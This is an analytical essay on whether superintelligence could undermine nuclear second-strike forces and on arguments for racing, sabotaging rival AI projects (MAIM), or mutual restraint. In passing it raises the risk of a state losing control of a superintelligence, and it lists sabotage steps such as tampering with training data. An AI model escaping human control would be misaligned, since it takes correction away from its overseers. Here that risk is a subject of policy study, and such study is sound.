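Even an attack that kills a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the captain concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. The Modern War Institute essay describes it as semi-automated and says that Russia has reportedly kept it. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an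 attack endangered its command system.

These arrangements make attacking the leadership less useful, but they don't protect the weapons. They also make accidental war more likely, since a false reading might set off a launch.

### Missile defence

Winter-Levy is sceptical that AI could produce a good enough missile shield. He cited a paper on the contest between missiles and defences by Laura Grego, a physicist who also co-chaired the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025). He thinks the attacker keeps large advantages because it can choose the direction of attack, use manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, add decoys that cost less than interceptors, or strike the shield itself. AI would need reliable data to tell decoys from warheads, and rivals can disguise or corrupt that data during their own missile tests.

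Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, model interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. How far an interceptor can reach depends on its speed and on how much time it has:

reach = interceptor speed × (missile burn time − release time)

The Russian Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. If the defence takes 45 seconds to spot the launch, identify it as a threat and fire (the release time), an interceptor has about 141 seconds to reach the missile before it burns out. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres a second can cover about 564 kilometres in that time, which is its reach. The number of interceptors needed against missiles launched from a single point is roughly proportional to one over the square of the reach.

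AI could speed up the decision to launch interceptors. If it cut the release time to 15 seconds, each interceptor's reach would grow to 684 kilometres and the shield would need about a third fewer interceptors. But the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds if it accepted a smaller payload. Against those missiles, the reach would fall to 340 kilometres even with the faster decision, and the shield would need nearly three times as many interceptors as it would without either change.

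A release time of 15 seconds also leaves almost no time for a human decision, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch. They expect about a fifth of the interceptors to need replacing every year. But developing a new missile takes years, so this countermeasure only helps a defender who starts early enough.

Fearon and Winter-Levy both expect that rivals would stop relying on missiles if a shield ever became nearly perfect. Russia is developing one alternative, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and a very long range. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon asks why this should be harder than smuggling drugs, given how many drugs get through.

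A government can tolerate losing some of its drug shipments, whereas if the rival found one bomb, it might start the war that the bomb was supposed to prevent. But the attacker would have to be confident of finding every bomb.

### How good would the attack have to be?

Suppose a state has ten submarines and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy all ten about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance for each were 99 per cent, it would destroy all ten about 90 per cent of the time.

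If a strike destroyed 98 per cent of China's 600 or so warheads, missile defences would have to stop the remaining 12. If they stopped each warhead with a probability of 90 per cent, 1.2 would get through on average, and the chance that none arrived would be about 28 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that none arrived, the defences would have to stop each warhead more than 99 per cent of the time. If China had 1,000 warheads, 20 would survive the same strike, and with a 90 per cent interception rate, the chance that none arrived would fall to 12 per cent.

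These figures, like the earlier example of 200 launchers, assume that each case is independent of the others. The results would change greatly if a single cause, such as a blind spot in the attacker's sensors, decided every case.

| | If each outcome is independent | If all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten submarines, 95% chance of destroying each | All destroyed 60% of the time | All destroyed 95% of the time; otherwise all ten survive |
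| Ten submarines, 99% chance of destroying each | All destroyed 90% of the time | All destroyed 99% of the time; otherwise all ten survive |
| Twelve warheads, 90% chance of stopping each | None arrives 28% of the time | None arrives 90% of the time; otherwise all 12 arrive |

If attacks on individual weapons tend to succeed or fail together, the attacker is more likely to disable the whole arsenal, but failure is also much worse. A flaw that affects every weapon would therefore be very valuable to an attacker, so states use different kinds of weapons and separate networks.

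Uncertainty about the odds also matters. Suppose the attacker's planners can't tell whether their chance of destroying each submarine is 99 per cent or 80 per cent, and think the two equally likely. Their chance of destroying all ten is only about 51 per cent. Fearon's point about testing is partly that planners will find it hard to narrow such a range.

Pimpale argues that a shield makes an imperfect first strike more tolerable. The example partly supports him, since 12 warheads arrive without the shield and one or two arrive with it. Analysts have long disagreed about whether such a reduction matters. Many academics think any substantial retaliation is unacceptable, so they see no use in a strike that destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

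In *The End of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command networks and missile defence, and concludes that American prospects for even this lesser goal are "poor and declining". However, that judgement is about emerging technologies in general, not superintelligence.

A leader would also have to trust the AI's information enough to order a strike. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI knew, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be willing to launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. Winter-Levy added that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is some evidence of restraint, but American leaders at the time didn't expect that attacking would make their advantage permanent.

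### If AI moves faster than the defender

Almost every countermeasure in this section takes time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge this in the 80,000 Hours interview when they discuss a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy said that the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, there are dangerous windows of vulnerability. Lalwani said that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence, and that governments should take it seriously even if they think it improbable.

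They also concede that the threatened state might not notice. It would see no change if the United States used better AI to analyse data it already collects, though it would notice if someone filled the ocean with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit. The most secret kind of advantage would therefore mainly help the attacker find weapons, and the attacker would have to destroy them with its existing forces.

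Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then. Armed forces have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and persuade their leaders, and he thinks this will happen more slowly than the technology advances. That is plausible for the attacker, but the same delays could affect the defender.

The defender has an advantage because some of its countermeasures are quick. A quieter class of submarine takes many years to build, but within days or weeks a worried government can send more of its existing submarines to sea, scatter its launchers and put up netting. It can also authorise junior officers to launch, though Winter-Levy warns that this, like driving the launchers faster, would make an accident more likely. A government can take these steps in time only if it suspects that it is in danger.

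## How the claim is used in arguments about the AI race

Besides protecting its weapons, a government that fears for its nuclear deterrent could try to build superintelligence first, sabotage its rival's attempt, or negotiate an agreement that neither side will build it. Writers on AI policy have argued for each of these policies, and all three arguments can start from the premise that superintelligence might neutralise a nuclear arsenal.

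### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to control superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
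2. China may build it, and would use the advantage to dominate the United States and its allies.
3. The United States can get there first.
4. Therefore the United States should race.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the first premise holds only if two things are true. AI must improve military power very quickly, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. It must also undermine nuclear deterrents, because otherwise the winner would gain only subnuclear dominance.

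Not everyone who wants to race relies on this claim. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That sentence mentions neither nuclear weapons nor superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the proposal as a project to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly, which goes well beyond its wording. A country might want AGI first for its economy or its conventional forces, and those reasons would still apply even if every nuclear arsenal proved safe from superintelligence.

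A 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is also ambiguous. It calls for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman read this as a call for a decisive advantage, but the phrase could equally describe subnuclear dominance.

### The argument for sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger to nuclear deterrents seriously but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a state will try to disable a rival's AI project if it believes the project threatens its survival. Since every major power can do this to the others, none can expect to win a race. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say it is already the default.

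The paper describes a series of increasingly drastic actions a state could take, beginning with espionage. The state might then recruit insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performs poorly for no clear reason. It would then move to open cyberattacks on datacentres and their power stations, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that defending against all of this is impractical. Burying a datacentre, for example, could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

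Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

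He gives these probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which multiply to about 25 per cent. Nuclear deterrence is his main reason for doubting the first premise. Even if he became certain of that premise, the combined probability would rise only to 36 per cent, because most of his doubt is about what the two governments would do.

The United States could try to reassure China instead. Delaney suggests that the country could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But a country with a decisive advantage could later change its mind, and nobody could punish it for doing so.

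RAND published a critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, about a week after the paper appeared. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also doubted that it would deter anyone, since a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, and so might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first objection by arguing that the bid for dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can even count as an act of war. This argument is much easier to accept if superintelligence would leave other states defenceless. If those states' nuclear weapons would still work, the project looks more like an ordinary, if alarming, attempt to get ahead.

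They reply to the second objection that trying brings extra burdens, because the racing state has to divert money from research to protect its project and put up with increasingly severe interference. This is at best a partial answer for a country that was going to build the datacentres anyway for commercial reasons. They argue more convincingly that MAIM does not need to deter every project to be useful, comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aims to stop the programme whether or not Iran is deterred.

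Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think sabotage could only slow AI development. They expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until developers can build dangerous AI without huge datacentres, which would leave saboteurs with no obvious target.

### Would fear of losing control be enough?

MAIM has a second justification, which does not depend on the nuclear claim. The paper argues that a state racing towards superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the racing state's allies would have reason to worry. The racing state could also accept a demand to stop more easily on these grounds, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten it too.

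Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could exist without the nuclear claim, but it would work differently. Suppose the United States proved that its AI was completely under control. This would reassure China if it feared only a loss of control, but would frighten it more if it feared for its nuclear deterrent, because the United States could use a controllable superintelligence against it. The two fears therefore call for different kinds of inspections and promises.

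A third possible motive is to remain a great power. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it loses that status, which could happen while all its missiles still worked. China might well hack American datacentres to prevent this. It seems less likely to fire missiles at them, because it would be risking nuclear war to avoid a decline that a country with a secure second strike can survive. The nuclear claim matters most for extreme responses such as missile strikes, where only a threat to a state's survival could justify the risk.

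MAIM also depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work for now. A state that bombs a rival's datacentres relies on its own arsenal to limit the retaliation, so it must act before that arsenal becomes vulnerable.

### The argument for restraint

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the argument for racing and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could disarm China, then China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it is finished. They consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

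- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This would be difficult for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. But then the race would be very close, and neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

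Espionage creates a further problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

They add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. An AI that can defeat any army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. And if the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over China, which would threaten the democracy the AI was meant to protect.

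The argument is strongest against people who want to race for defensive reasons, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate the world would still want superintelligence even if it learned that China was unaware of it.

Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper, this paper uses game theory to assess whether a race is inevitable. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation. The numbers are illustrative, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

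| | The usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. In Katzke and Futerman's version, which they call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. With their numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in nine.

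Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the first column and make two changes. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because they doubt that any country could get far enough ahead to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, including nuclear instability. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is right in the strict sense of dominance, but with their numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

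Their case therefore also depends on a state's choice affecting its rival's. Suppose China has an 80 per cent chance of holding back if the United States does, but only a 20 per cent chance if the United States races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to the United States on average, and racing 1.4. If China's choice doesn't depend on what the United States does, holding back loses this advantage.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows what an agreement would have to achieve. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. To change its decision, an agreement would need enough inspection to bring the chance of China building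 one below 10 per cent.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also argue for restraint, but they are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless, but the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race could provoke China into competing.

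### Fearon's objection

Fearon rejects the shared premise. He concludes that the chance of AGI producing decisive "wonder weapons" or overturning the balance of power is too low to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. He argues partly from the technical difficulty of a disarming strike and partly from what military superiority is worth against a nuclear state.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. The United States still can't safely invade it, and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid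 the side with the better army. Even if AI made one country enormously rich, it would still have to compete with its rivals over how much risk of nuclear war to accept.

If Fearon is right, the most urgent reason for racing disappears, although the economic and conventional military reasons remain. MAIM would have to rely mainly on the fear of losing control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. The argument for restraint fares better because Katzke and Futerman don't need the claim to be true. They say that racing is too dangerous if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state, and Fearon says that there is much less reason to race if it couldn't.

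A supporter of racing could answer that superintelligence has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of working against nuclear arsenals, which is too low to provoke China into an attack but high enough that the United States would not want China to have superintelligence first. Fearon doesn't fully answer this, because he gives no figure for how unlikely the threat is or how unlikely it would have to be before a government could ignore it.

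### What a frightened state might do

Governments will act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching or what it will do. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, warns in another chapter that a state might think a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, and that the pressure to strike first "could become overwhelming" even if its information was incomplete. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines, treaties and a shared understanding of deterrence, whereas the situation in AI can change within weeks or months.

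A false belief could start a war. Suppose a country's leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AI project will disarm them. They could remove that danger by bombing the rival's datacentres, with a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. If they consider being disarmed as bad as nuclear war, they will attack. They will do so even if the true chance of being disarmed is 1 per cent, unless somebody can convince them of it.

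An attack is only one of the ways in which a frightened state might respond:

- **Build more weapons.** Fearon expects threatened states to restore their second strike by expanding or improving their forces, and warns that this kind of arms race has dangers of its own.
- **Hide them in stranger places.** He mentions the seabed and remote orbits in space. He also passes on a suggestion that Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow them.
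- **Prepare to launch faster.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nuclear states would move towards hair-trigger alert, and would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Launch on warning is the obvious example.
- **Automate the decision to launch.** Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" as a precedent.
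- **Go to war early.** Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

States that fear superintelligence could neutralise their deterrents might build more warheads and hide them better. That makes a disarming strike harder, so their response could help make the claim false. They might also make launches faster and more automatic, which makes a disarming strike harder too but raises the risk of accidental war.

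Leaders may also not be frightened enough to do any of this. Mueller notes that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to make better use of it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could effectively control an AI built by a private company. In that case they would want spies in American laboratories, and bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive.

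If beliefs are the main danger, it isn't obvious whether AI development should go faster or slower. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and leaves them less time to understand each other. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which is hard to expect from a state that thinks its lead could disarm its rivals.

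Some of MAIM's critics want to make attacks on AI projects less useful. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, much as the superpowers stabilised the Cold War by protecting their nuclear forces. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to sabotage. A rival that believed superintelligence could neutralise its nuclear deterrent might see a well-protected American datacentre as preparation for disarming it.
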